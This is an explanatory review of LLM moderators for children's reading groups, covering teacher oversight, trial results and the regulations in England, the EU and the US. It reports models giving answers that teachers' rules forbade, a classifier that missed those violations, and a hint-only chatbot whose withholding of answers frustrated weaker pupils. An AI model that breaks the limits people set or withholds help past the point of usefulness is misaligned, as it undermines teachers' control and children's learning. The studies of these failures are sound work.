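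It would probably be better to give every child a microphone with a button to hold down while speaking. The software could then identify who was talking and detect when they had finished, and the children could still say whatever they wanted. The MyST recordings show that pupils of about the right age can use such a button when alone with a tutor. None of the studies above tested this with groups, where children may forget the button when they get absorbed in the discussion.

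Another option is for the model to help a teacher, without dealing with the children directly. In *SparkTales* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests questions and story ideas to a teacher, who leads two children in telling a story online. In a test with eight teachers and eight pairs of children, the researchers found that the teachers guided the sessions better and the children took a more active part. But this design needs a teacher for every pair, and few classes have that many teachers.

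## Classroom use and teacher interviews: what a teacher can see and correct

One teacher can't sit with every group at once, so she has to oversee an LLM moderator mostly from a distance. There are four ways to do this:

| Form of oversight | What the teacher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Chooses the passage, corrects the answer key and writes rules for the model | The model may break the rules |
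| Approving each message | Reads every draft before the children do, and edits or blocks it | It takes most of her attention |
| Watching live | Follows the chats, or a summary of them, and steps in | The children have already read the mistake |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the chats or the model's feedback after the lesson | It comes too late for that discussion |

Automatic release checks can take over some of this work, but someone still has to deal with whatever they miss.

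### Fourteen messages a minute

Suppose a class of 28 splits into seven groups of four, and the moderator sends each group a message every 30 seconds. A teacher who approved each message would have to read 14 a minute, or about one every four seconds, and 210 over a fifteen-minute discussion.

To judge a message, the teacher would also need to know what the children had just said. If reading and deciding took ten seconds, each minute of discussion would create 140 seconds of work, more than two adults could do even if they did nothing else. A moderator that spoke every two minutes would cut this to 35 seconds a minute. She could keep up with that in principle, but drafts would pile up whenever she stopped to help a child, and a reply that arrives a minute late may answer a question the group has already settled.

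### A trial in which tutors approved every message

The best evidence on this kind of oversight comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a trial by Google and Eedi, an online maths platform. It tested LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi in maths lessons at five UK secondary schools. When they got a question wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint and the other 74 had a one-to-one chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software decided at random whether the tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each draft.

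The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4 per cent if it includes drafts in which they edited only one or two characters, nearly always to delete or change an emoji. A review after the trial found no harmful messages and five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. However, the reviewers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The count would therefore miss any false statement that a tutor approved without noticing, so the true error rate may be higher.

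Most of the edits had little to do with facts. About 44 per cent changed the pace, typically to let a pupil who had found the answer move on instead of answering another question about it. Another 34 per cent made the message clearer or more accurate, and 20 per cent changed its tone. Software that checked only for leaked answers and false statements would have approved most of these drafts.

Pupils learned at least as much with LearnLM and a supervising tutor as with a tutor alone:

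| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the second try | Correct on the next topic's first question |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage on the next topic is encouraging but uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The LearnLM results include the tutors' corrections, so they don't show how well the model would have taught alone. LearnLM's task was also easier than a story moderator's, because its prompt included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. The researchers say the trial is limited evidence for subjects such as literature.

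The trial also had more staff than an ordinary lesson, with tutors on call online during the lessons in addition to the schools' own teachers. Each chat had only one pupil. After the trial, the researchers tested how many chats a tutor could handle at once. Six tutors played pupils and started new chats a minute apart until the tutors answering could not keep up. Tutors managed an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM, compared with 2.3 when they wrote everything themselves.

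A supervised chat had about eight drafts in about five minutes, so 3.5 chats at once produce between five and six drafts a minute. The invented class produces 14 drafts a minute. If its teacher changed a quarter of them, as the tutors did, she would rewrite three or four messages every minute. By these figures, seven groups would need two or three trained adults just to approve messages.

Approving only part of the moderator's output is more practical. A teacher could approve messages for one group while she sat with it, at a rate of only two a minute. If the moderator also wrote personal feedback for each child, as Tahir and colleagues' does, she could hold it back and read all 28 pieces after the lesson.

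### Rules that teachers write in advance

Setting the model's limits before a lesson takes none of the teacher's attention during it. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what teachers do when they can write these limits themselves. Sixteen teachers in Washington state used Colleague AI's system with 878 middle- and high-school students, who had 1,479 one-on-one chats with the model. Almost half the chats were in English lessons. Two of the six researchers work for Colleague AI.

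Each teacher wrote an opening message for the students and a hidden prompt for the model. The prompt could set the model's role, the kind of questions it asked, the length of its replies and when the task was finished. Educational researchers wrote an underlying general prompt that instructed the model to guide students and not simply give answers. About a fifth of the teachers' prompts repeated the ban on direct answers, and only about one in twenty instructed the model to wait for the student to try before it helped.

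The model gave a final answer in 16.2 per cent of chats where the teacher's prompt did not forbid it, and in 7.7 per cent where the prompt did. When students asked outright for the answer, the figure was 26.1 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when they did not. Liu and colleagues credit the teachers' rule with the lower rate, but teachers chose whether to include it, and those who did may have set tasks with no short answer to give away. The rule is still worth writing, since it takes a few seconds.

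Shallow discussion was more common than answer-giving. In 38 per cent of chats, the student's thinking stayed below the level the teacher had aimed for. This rose to 46 per cent when the teacher wanted analysis or reasoning from evidence. In a chat about Mara, for example, a student could discuss the kite throughout but only retell the story. Students came closer to the intended level, by about a fifth of a level on a four-level scale, when the prompt included a criterion for finishing, such as giving two points backed by evidence.

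These results depend on GPT-4.1 mini, which classified the chats. A researcher who separately classified 50 of them agreed with it 87 per cent of the time on the most important judgements. But the model recorded no explicit violations of teachers' rules, even though it found final answers in 7.7 per cent of the chats where the teacher had banned direct answers. Some of these answers may have come after the student had worked hard, but an alert based on the model's judgement of violations would never have gone off.

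Teachers can also check the material in advance. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* reports on a study of seven maths teachers who used ChatGPT to adapt problems to their students' interests. The title describes one of ChatGPT's suggestions, which was a poor fit because everything in Minecraft is made of blocks. A teacher can easily reject an idea like this the evening before the lesson. She could just as easily correct an answer key that wrongly says Mara hid the kite in the shed, but only if she knows which story the children will get. Tahir and colleagues' moderator picks passages at random, so a teacher using it can't know in advance which answer key to check.

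### Quiet pupils and the teacher's view of the class

A teacher learns a lot about a class from the questions children ask her. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when many of those questions went to a chatbot. Over six weeks, 157 eighth-graders in six classes of about 26 at a South Korean middle school wrote English paragraphs with the help of WriteAid, which gave step-by-step guidance instead of direct answers. The researchers observed three lessons and interviewed the teacher.

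WriteAid answered simple questions about spelling and grammar, so the teacher had more time to walk around and check on pupils' progress. But pupils often went to the teacher first, and the teacher had to keep asking if they had tried the chatbot.

In every lesson the researchers observed, four or five pupils took up most of the teacher's attention. The quieter ones turned to WriteAid, and the teacher said pupils who had asked few questions before now asked even fewer. Pupils also asked stronger classmates fewer questions, although some compared the chatbot's replies with one another.

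This made it harder for the teacher to notice what the class was struggling with. Previously, when several pupils asked about the same thing, the teacher would stop everyone for a short lesson on it. Now pupils asked many of those questions in private chats. The sentences they wrote with WriteAid didn't reveal the problem either. In the lowest-scoring group, 86 per cent of these sentences were grammatical. But when those pupils wrote on the same topic without help two or three weeks later, they correctly reused only 14 per cent of the sentences, compared with 66 per cent for the highest-scoring group. The researchers formed the groups from scores on that same unaided essay, so some of this gap was inevitable.

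The study had no comparison classes and covered only three lessons. Its pupils also worked individually, whereas children in a reading group hear one another. Still, a moderator could hide the same kind of difficulty from the teacher. Ruth might ask the moderator, instead of the teacher, what the foreign doctor in "Magic Apples" wants. If she then copies Nadia's answer, a teacher reading the chat would see a sensible question and a correct answer.

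WriteAid's refusal to give direct answers also caused problems for some pupils. In a sample of 15 pupils, those in the middle and lowest groups expressed confusion or annoyance about 11 or 12 times per writing session, compared with about 4 times in the highest group. Some kept replying "I don't know". Myung and colleagues conclude that withholding answers can backfire with weaker pupils when time is short. A teacher therefore needs to be able to release answers as well as block them. If a group has spent five minutes confused about whose kite it is, she should be able to have the moderator tell them.

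### What teachers and pupils ask for

*Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* reports the most detailed interviews about an AI agent in group work. At a workshop, 33 teachers worked in groups of three with the voice agent Phoenix. They discussed their favourite fruit, ranked items for surviving a shipwreck and thought of new items to add. Afterwards, 22 answered a written survey and 11 joined focus groups. The teachers had signed up for a programme that probably attracted people curious about technology. They mainly taught older students, mostly in science, technology and maths, so teachers of eight-year-olds might have different concerns.

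Many of the teachers' hopes were about the groups they couldn't be with. They thought an agent could give these groups hints without revealing answers, and notice when a group had misunderstood something or drifted off task. Some wanted it to argue with students or to support those still learning the language.

The teachers also worried that students would provoke Phoenix for fun, that it would interrupt a good conversation, and that parents would object to a device that was always listening. One teacher imagined Phoenix insisting, in front of students, that a group had ranked the radio ninth when it had ranked it fourth. Having to argue about it, the teacher said, "would undermine teacher authority so much". This fear is reasonable, because two of the five errors that reviewers found in LearnLM's drafts misstated the answer a pupil had chosen.

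Teachers asked for controls that were hard to reconcile. Several wanted Phoenix to speak only when invited, or to ask "Can I add something?" before joining in. Others wanted it to challenge weak arguments and draw in quieter students, which it can't do if it has to wait for an invitation. A teacher could get some of both by changing the setting during a lesson, for example by keeping Phoenix silent for the first five minutes and then having it invite anyone who hadn't spoken.

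The agent's voice may also need to be adjustable. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 33 teachers and found that groups tended to treat Phoenix as a tool when it had a British accent, and were more likely to treat it as a group member when it had an Indian or African American accent. This evidence is weak because each accent had only two to four groups and a different researcher ran the sessions for each one. A questionnaire also found no significant differences. It would be sensible to try a few voices with children before choosing one.

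*Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day summer camp where 24 pupils solved maths problems in groups with an AI "peer" and then designed a better one. The pupils, too, wanted to control when it spoke, how much it said and what kind of help it gave. They wanted hints and error checks before direct answers, and preferred a friendly expert to an exaggerated character. Their preference for hints may not be typical, since children who spend part of their summer on maths may be more willing than most to work for an answer.

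In a group, it also matters which child has the controls. If Ben can silence the moderator whenever it invites Aisha to speak, participation becomes more unequal. A safer design would let any child ask for a minute of quiet and let the teacher decide whether to release answers.

### Whether teachers catch the model's mistakes

Giving teachers control helps only if they notice when to use it. The teachers who wanted to limit Phoenix sometimes deferred to it themselves, asking it to settle disagreements and changing their rankings to match one the model had made up. One group could not decide among a rope, a fishing kit and a mirror until Phoenix gave its view. The researchers compare this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output because it seems objective. However, nothing was at stake, and one teacher said the group would not have let Phoenix choose if lives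 had really depended on it.

Teachers may also approve a model's writing without much scrutiny. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that teachers often pass on AI-written feedback with little or no change. They could be doing so because the feedback is good or because they haven't read it closely, and an approval rate, such as the 76.4 per cent in the LearnLM trial, doesn't show which.

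*AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) tested trainee teachers' judgement more directly. Each of 273 trainees received feedback on a maths learning goal from an expert, another trainee or a language model, and had to identify the source. They recognised the model's feedback 36 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing among the three. They based their guesses on the length of the message rather than its quality, and rated the model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it.

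More reassuringly, only the quality of the feedback was significantly linked to how much of it the trainees used. They seem to have recognised useful advice without knowing where it came from. But they had time to read one message carefully. A teacher who glances at a screen while helping another group has a much harder task, especially if the mistake is a friendly reply that rejects a good answer.

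No published study seems to measure how many of a moderator's mistakes a teacher catches while teaching. Researchers could find out by replaying recorded discussions with planted errors, such as a false statement about the story, a leaked answer and a rejected good idea, while the teacher works with another group. They should record both whether she notices each error and how long she takes. If a message appears every 30 seconds, four more will have followed a mistake by the time she spots it two minutes later.

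### Dashboards and alerts

A dashboard is a screen that shows the teacher what is happening in several chats at once. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), teachers said they wanted to see who was ahead, who was behind and who was struggling, without too much information. Liu and colleagues describe a fairly simple dashboard that showed whether each student had started or finished, when they were last active and how many messages they had sent. Students could call the teacher into a chat by typing "@", and the teacher could get a summary with one click.

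The ten teachers interviewed considered this visibility essential and said that early sessions without it had been hard to supervise. But teachers still had to read the chats to check that students were working properly. Some students would have looked busy from their message counts alone, but they had failed to get an answer out of the system and then pasted in one from ChatGPT.

Summaries save time, but they can hide what a teacher most needs to see. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), teachers liked automatic summaries of students' chats because they were clear and easy to read, but found them ambiguous about how engaged a student had been. If a model moderating a discussion wrongly rejects a child's answer, its summary may also hide that mistake by describing the child as having misunderstood the story.

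*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) recommends showing teachers summaries by default instead of full chats, because students who feel watched may stop asking honest questions and teachers don't have time to read everything. It also recommends treating warning signs as reasons to look at a chat, not as proof of a problem. Summaries make sense for private chats, but a reading group's discussion is already shared, so letting the teacher read it takes away less privacy. The teacher also needs the children's actual words to correct a mistake.

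*ClassAid* (2026) combines both approaches for programming lessons. It alerts the teacher in real time to possible problems with the chatbot, the way a student is working or the results. The teacher can click on a student's card to read the full conversation, and can change how the chatbot gives help. A moderator could offer the same options for each group, along with a button to pause it.

Alerts become a burden if too many are false. Suppose 2 per cent of the 210 messages in the invented class, or about four, contain a serious mistake. Software that catches 80 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good messages would raise about 14 alerts in fifteen minutes, and only three or four would be real. The teacher would get an alert nearly every minute and would probably soon stop checking them. If the software wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the good messages, there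 would be about five alerts, most of them real.

Even people find it difficult to judge whether a hint gives too much away, so alerts about the quality of the moderator's replies may stay unreliable for some time. Other alerts don't require judgement. In a text chat, software can notify the teacher when Ruth hasn't written anything for five minutes, when the moderator has sent more messages than the children, or when a group has asked for help. The request button shouldn't be the only way to get the teacher's attention, because the pupils in Myung and colleagues' study who stopped asking their teacher for help might not press it either.

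No published study seems to have tested whether a dashboard helps teachers catch a moderator's mistakes. The planted-error experiment could test this if some teachers saw the full chats, some saw summaries and others saw alerts.

### Letting the teacher lead the talk

Another way to keep the teacher in control is to give the model a job that doesn't involve talking to children. Meyer, in *“Discussion Moments” Is Our AI Battery for the Social Classroom*, describes a feature he led at Amplify, a curriculum publisher, for middle-school maths lessons. Pupils type answers to an open question, and a language model picks a few that would be good to compare. The teacher gets a screen that might show four pupils' answers and the question "Which one is not like the others?" The teacher also gets a suggested script, but leads the discussion.

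People make most of the teaching decisions in advance. For each problem, Amplify's curriculum specialists read thousands of earlier answers, decided whether the problem was worth discussing and wrote a separate prompt telling the model what to look for. In one format, the model finds a common wrong answer, and the class looks for what is valuable in it before correcting it.

This is a developer's account of his own product, and it gives no results for pupils' learning or participation. Meyer says a couple of hundred teachers have joined pilots and recruiting them was unusually easy. That suggests teachers want help with discussions, but it isn't evidence that this feature provides it. His view that teachers are far better than computers at leading a conversation is plausible, but he bases it on experience, not a comparison.

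The design would work for stories. All 28 children could write down why Mara gave the kite back before seeing anyone else's ideas, so Owen couldn't copy Nadia. The model could then pick one answer about guilt, one about fear of being seen and one based on a misreading of the passage. The teacher would check these choices on one screen before the class saw them, instead of reading 210 messages. A bad choice would probably lead to a dull comparison rather than to a child being told that her good answer was wrong.

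The model could still favour some children over others. A reader commenting on Meyer's post asks whether the system records whose answers it has already used, because a slight bias towards one style of writing could leave the same pupils out for months. Counting how often each child's answer appears would reveal this, and the software could then give priority to children whose answers had rarely been used.

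A bigger drawback is that the whole class shares one conversation. In a fifteen-minute discussion, each of 28 children could speak for about 32 seconds on average, even if the teacher said nothing. In a group of four, each could speak for almost four minutes. A class could combine the two formats by first talking in small groups without a moderator, as the children who argued about the fox did. Each child would then write an answer, and the teacher would lead a shorter class discussion of the answers the model picked. She could walk around and listen while the groups talked, since she would have no messages to approve.

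## What laws and official standards require

A school that wants a language model to lead its reading groups also has to check what governments allow. Official documents show what governments require, which they often decide before anyone knows what works. None of the main rules names LLM moderators, so the requirements depend largely on which existing category such a system fits.

### England's product safety standards

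The most detailed requirements are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England that the department updated in January 2026. The standards are mainly for companies that supply schools. They are guidance, not law, although they refer to legal duties that companies and schools already have. The department's training material for school staff, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), advises staff always to follow the standards.

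The department sorts products by use. A moderator would probably count as "learner engagement and interaction", which includes collaborative projects with classmates and AI systems. It might also count as a digital assistant. The rules on giving answers apply to both categories.

By default, a product should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask for the learner's own thinking, start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". This is stricter than Tahir and colleagues' prompt, which requires only that the pupil has had a chance to respond, so a pupil who types "who cares?" would meet the prompt's condition without making a genuine attempt.

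However, the rule seems to be written for one learner at a time. Nadia's guess about the foreign doctor in "Magic Apples" was a genuine attempt, so a moderator could arguably meet the standard by confirming it before the other three children had tried. To prevent this, developers would have to read "learner" as every child in the group.

The department also expects products to detect when learners get the system to do their thinking and to report this to teachers. Its examples include clicking a button to reveal a solution and pasting text into an answer box. Software that checked only for those actions would miss Owen's case, because he typed "the lad" himself after reading Nadia's message.

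The standards on manipulation apply more directly to how a moderator talks to children. They prohibit flattery, giving the example "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", which is very close to "Brilliant thinking, Nadia!" They also prohibit pressure to conform, such as telling a learner that her peers have already finished. A moderator that tried to include Ruth by pointing out that everyone else had answered would probably break this rule.

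Products should also keep their questions to the learning task and avoid prompting children to disclose personal feelings. "How would you feel if your brother was about to miss his competition because of you?" is therefore questionable even when it doesn't give away the answer, and "How did Mara feel?" is safer. Giving an agent a name or character, or having it use phrases like "I think", is acceptable only in short role-play with a clear teaching purpose, so developers would have trouble justifying the names Blue and Phoenix for agents that children use every week.

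Filtering has to work throughout a conversation and take account of the children's age and the context. A filter that ignores context might block a fairy tale because a wolf eats someone. The group chat may bring further duties. The department notes that the Online Safety Act regulates generative AI services that let users share content with one another, as pupils in a shared chat room do. The Act exempts some services that schools provide themselves, so whether it applies may depend on who runs the chat.

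The product has to record what pupils write and how the model replies. It should alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests a safeguarding problem, and it should look for signs of distress and direct the child to human help. It should also show teachers how long each learner uses it and set a time limit that learners can't bypass. A moderator could send all these alerts and still reject Aisha's good answer without the teacher finding out, because a mistaken judgement about a story is neither harmful content nor a safeguarding matter.

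The department expects suppliers to do "sufficient testing with a diverse and realistic range of potential users", to test again whenever the model changes, and to involve children in testing products meant for them. Tahir and colleagues' one test, with simulated pupils, falls well short of that, and their abstract would not meet the requirement that suppliers support their claims with robust evidence. But the department doesn't define "sufficient" or set a maximum error rate, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different amounts of testing.

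### The minister's remark about chatbots

The standards may soon matter more. On 10 November 2026, the department gave details of a government-run scheme to certify that products are safe (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). Ministers may legally require companies to take part if too few join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). The scheme was still at the consultation stage and not yet binding.

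A week later, the education magazine Tes reported that the education minister Paul Waugh had said AI chatbots should not be used in schools (*AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). He was responding to a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential to harm pupils. His answer does not ban chatbots or withdraw the department's standards.

Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of the department's policy. The standards explicitly cover chatbots and personal tutors. In a written answer in March, the department described its AI tutoring trials as a way to gather evidence about attainment (Parallel Parliament, *Education*, 2026). *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) describes plans for a wider AI tutoring programme, which tutors feared would lack human oversight.

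The remark would fit if Waugh meant general-purpose chatbots rather than products built for schools. Even then, a moderator is hard to classify, because it can be a general-purpose model given a page of instructions. A school considering one would be sensible to ask the department before relying on that distinction.

### When a moderator is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding who gets a place, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes evaluations that steer a pupil's learning.

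Leading a discussion is not on the list, so the classification depends on what else the moderator does. These are likely readings of the text, not official rulings:

| What the moderator does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Presents the passage, asks questions and invites children to speak | Not high-risk |
| Suggests during the chat that a child look at the passage again | Unclear, but probably not high-risk |
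| Writes feedback on how well each child understood the story | Probably high-risk |
| Scores the children and uses the scores to choose their next passage | High-risk |
| Infers emotions from children's faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

Tahir and colleagues' moderator would probably be high-risk because it assesses each pupil at the end. A developer could argue that a few encouraging comments do not evaluate learning outcomes. The preamble to the Act partly supports this argument, because it focuses on systems that could shape the course of a person's education and career. The argument is weaker if the teacher uses the comments to decide what each child does next.

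The Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour. Feedback on what Ruth understood and how much she joined in would very likely count as profiling. Removing the feedback would therefore do more to keep a moderator out of the high-risk class than having a teacher check it.

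A school that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade pupils can also change the system's status under the Act and count as its provider, with most of the duties a developer would have.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements come closer than the English standards to what a teacher supervising seven groups needs, though the Act doesn't specify how many groups one person can oversee.

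None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law postponed their August 2026 start date. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this date covers education.

The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools has applied since February 2025. The European Commission reads it as covering faces, voices and other biometric data, but not typed words. The ban limits how developers could improve Blue, the moderator that was slow to notice when a boy fell silent under pressure. Using a camera to detect discomfort in his face would probably be illegal in an EU classroom unless the developer could justify it on safety grounds. Software that detected only that he hadn't spoken for two minutes would not be inferring an emotion.

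### Children's data in the United States

American federal law mostly regulates what information companies collect from children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers commercial online services directed at children under 13, and those whose operators know they have users of that age. Operators generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from these children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

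Under the rule, a typed answer counts as personal information once the service links it to something that identifies the child, such as a full name or an account the service can recognise over time. A recording of a child's voice counts even without a name.

An exception covers companies that use a recording only to respond to a child's specific request and delete it immediately. A moderator would be hard to fit within this exception, because children in a reading group are mostly answering questions rather than making requests, and because the exception doesn't apply if the company also collects other personal information. Identifying speakers from voice samples would make it harder still to qualify, because the amended rule lists voiceprints as personal information.

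Under FTC guidance, schools can often consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for education. The FTC proposed adding this permission to its children's privacy rule but left it out of the 2025 amendments. In the FTC's view, a company needs separate consent from parents to pass children's data to others for training AI.

Companies also must not keep the data indefinitely, and they need a written policy for deleting it. Teachers need logs to find mistakes after a lesson, so developers have to keep them long enough for teachers to read, but no longer than they can justify.

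Another federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, gives parents the right to see their child's education records at schools that receive federal money. A discussion transcript kept by the school or its supplier could be such a record. When a record covers several pupils, parents are entitled to see only the part about their own child. This rule works well for a test paper, but Aisha's parents may not understand her remark "No, because she looked at the woodpile" without seeing the remark from Ben that it answered.

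### Age limits and restrictions on young pupils

AI companies set their own minimum ages, which can exclude a reading group of eight-year-olds even where no law does. In 2025, OpenAI required ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be 18. Google let younger children use Gemini through accounts that a parent or school managed.

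The terms for developers matter more, since a moderator usually reaches the model through its developer's account. In 2025, Google's terms barred developers from using the Gemini API in services aimed at under-18s, and OpenAI's terms barred business customers from sending it personal information about children under 13. Tahir and colleagues' design sends pupils' names and messages to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Companies often revise these terms and sometimes agree different terms with education customers, so a school should ask its supplier which contract covers its pupils.

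Some school systems have adopted the same age threshold. The Vancouver School Board gave Microsoft Copilot accounts to all students aged 13 and over in June 2026, according to *Does a thirteen-year-old really need an AI chatbot account in school?* (Fishman, 2026), an opinion piece that criticises the decision.

Singapore's education ministry said in a letter to The Straits Times, *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026), that learning stays "print-first" at younger ages and that schools introduce AI gradually. Teachers may withhold it. On the national learning platform, teachers must switch on the AI assistant and can limit how often pupils interact with it. The assistant prompts pupils to think instead of simply giving them answers.

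A moderator with those controls would suit the teachers who wanted Phoenix to speak less. But in *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reader replied that such safeguards describe intentions, not outcomes. The reader noted that in February the education minister told parliament the ministry had no Singaporean data on whether using AI erodes cognitive abilities.

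In November 2026, Vietnam's science minister supported restricting AI for younger students and possibly banning it, because he feared that relying on it too much would weaken their independent thinking (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam’s science minister backs possible AI ban for younger students*, 2026). His statement was not a rule.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. It sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, fairness and the inclusion of children. The guidance isn't binding, and its principles are too general to settle how a moderator should respond to Nadia.

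### How the rules match the four failures

| Failure | Closest requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | England: no full solution before a genuine attempt | Classmates who haven't tried yet |
| Errors about the text or a child's answer | EU: appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Moderators that don't assess pupils, and how many errors are too many |
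| Uneven participation | England: a report on how long each learner uses the product | Who does the talking |
| Weak oversight | EU: people able to override and stop a high-risk system, from December 2027 | How quickly a teacher must be able to notice a mistake |

The rules on giving answers are the most specific, and a developer could check for much of what the English standard requires before release. The rules on accuracy are much vaguer. European and British data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so parents could challenge the feedback if the moderator wrongly recorded that Ruth had misunderstood the story. They would have no similar claim if it wrongly told the whole group that Mara hid the kite under the bed.

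None of these rules requires a moderator to share out the talk fairly. The English report on usage time would show fifteen minutes for each of four children, even if Nadia wrote half the words and Ruth wrote none. Equality law might help if the difference in participation followed race or disability, for instance because the speech recogniser kept failing to recognise the speech of children with a particular accent, but it wouldn't help Aisha if Ben simply answered first every time.

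A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring products to show teachers each child's share of participation, which text-chat software can already calculate. A target of equal shares would be riskier, because companies could meet it by making children speak in strict turns, which would hinder arguments like Sylvia's.
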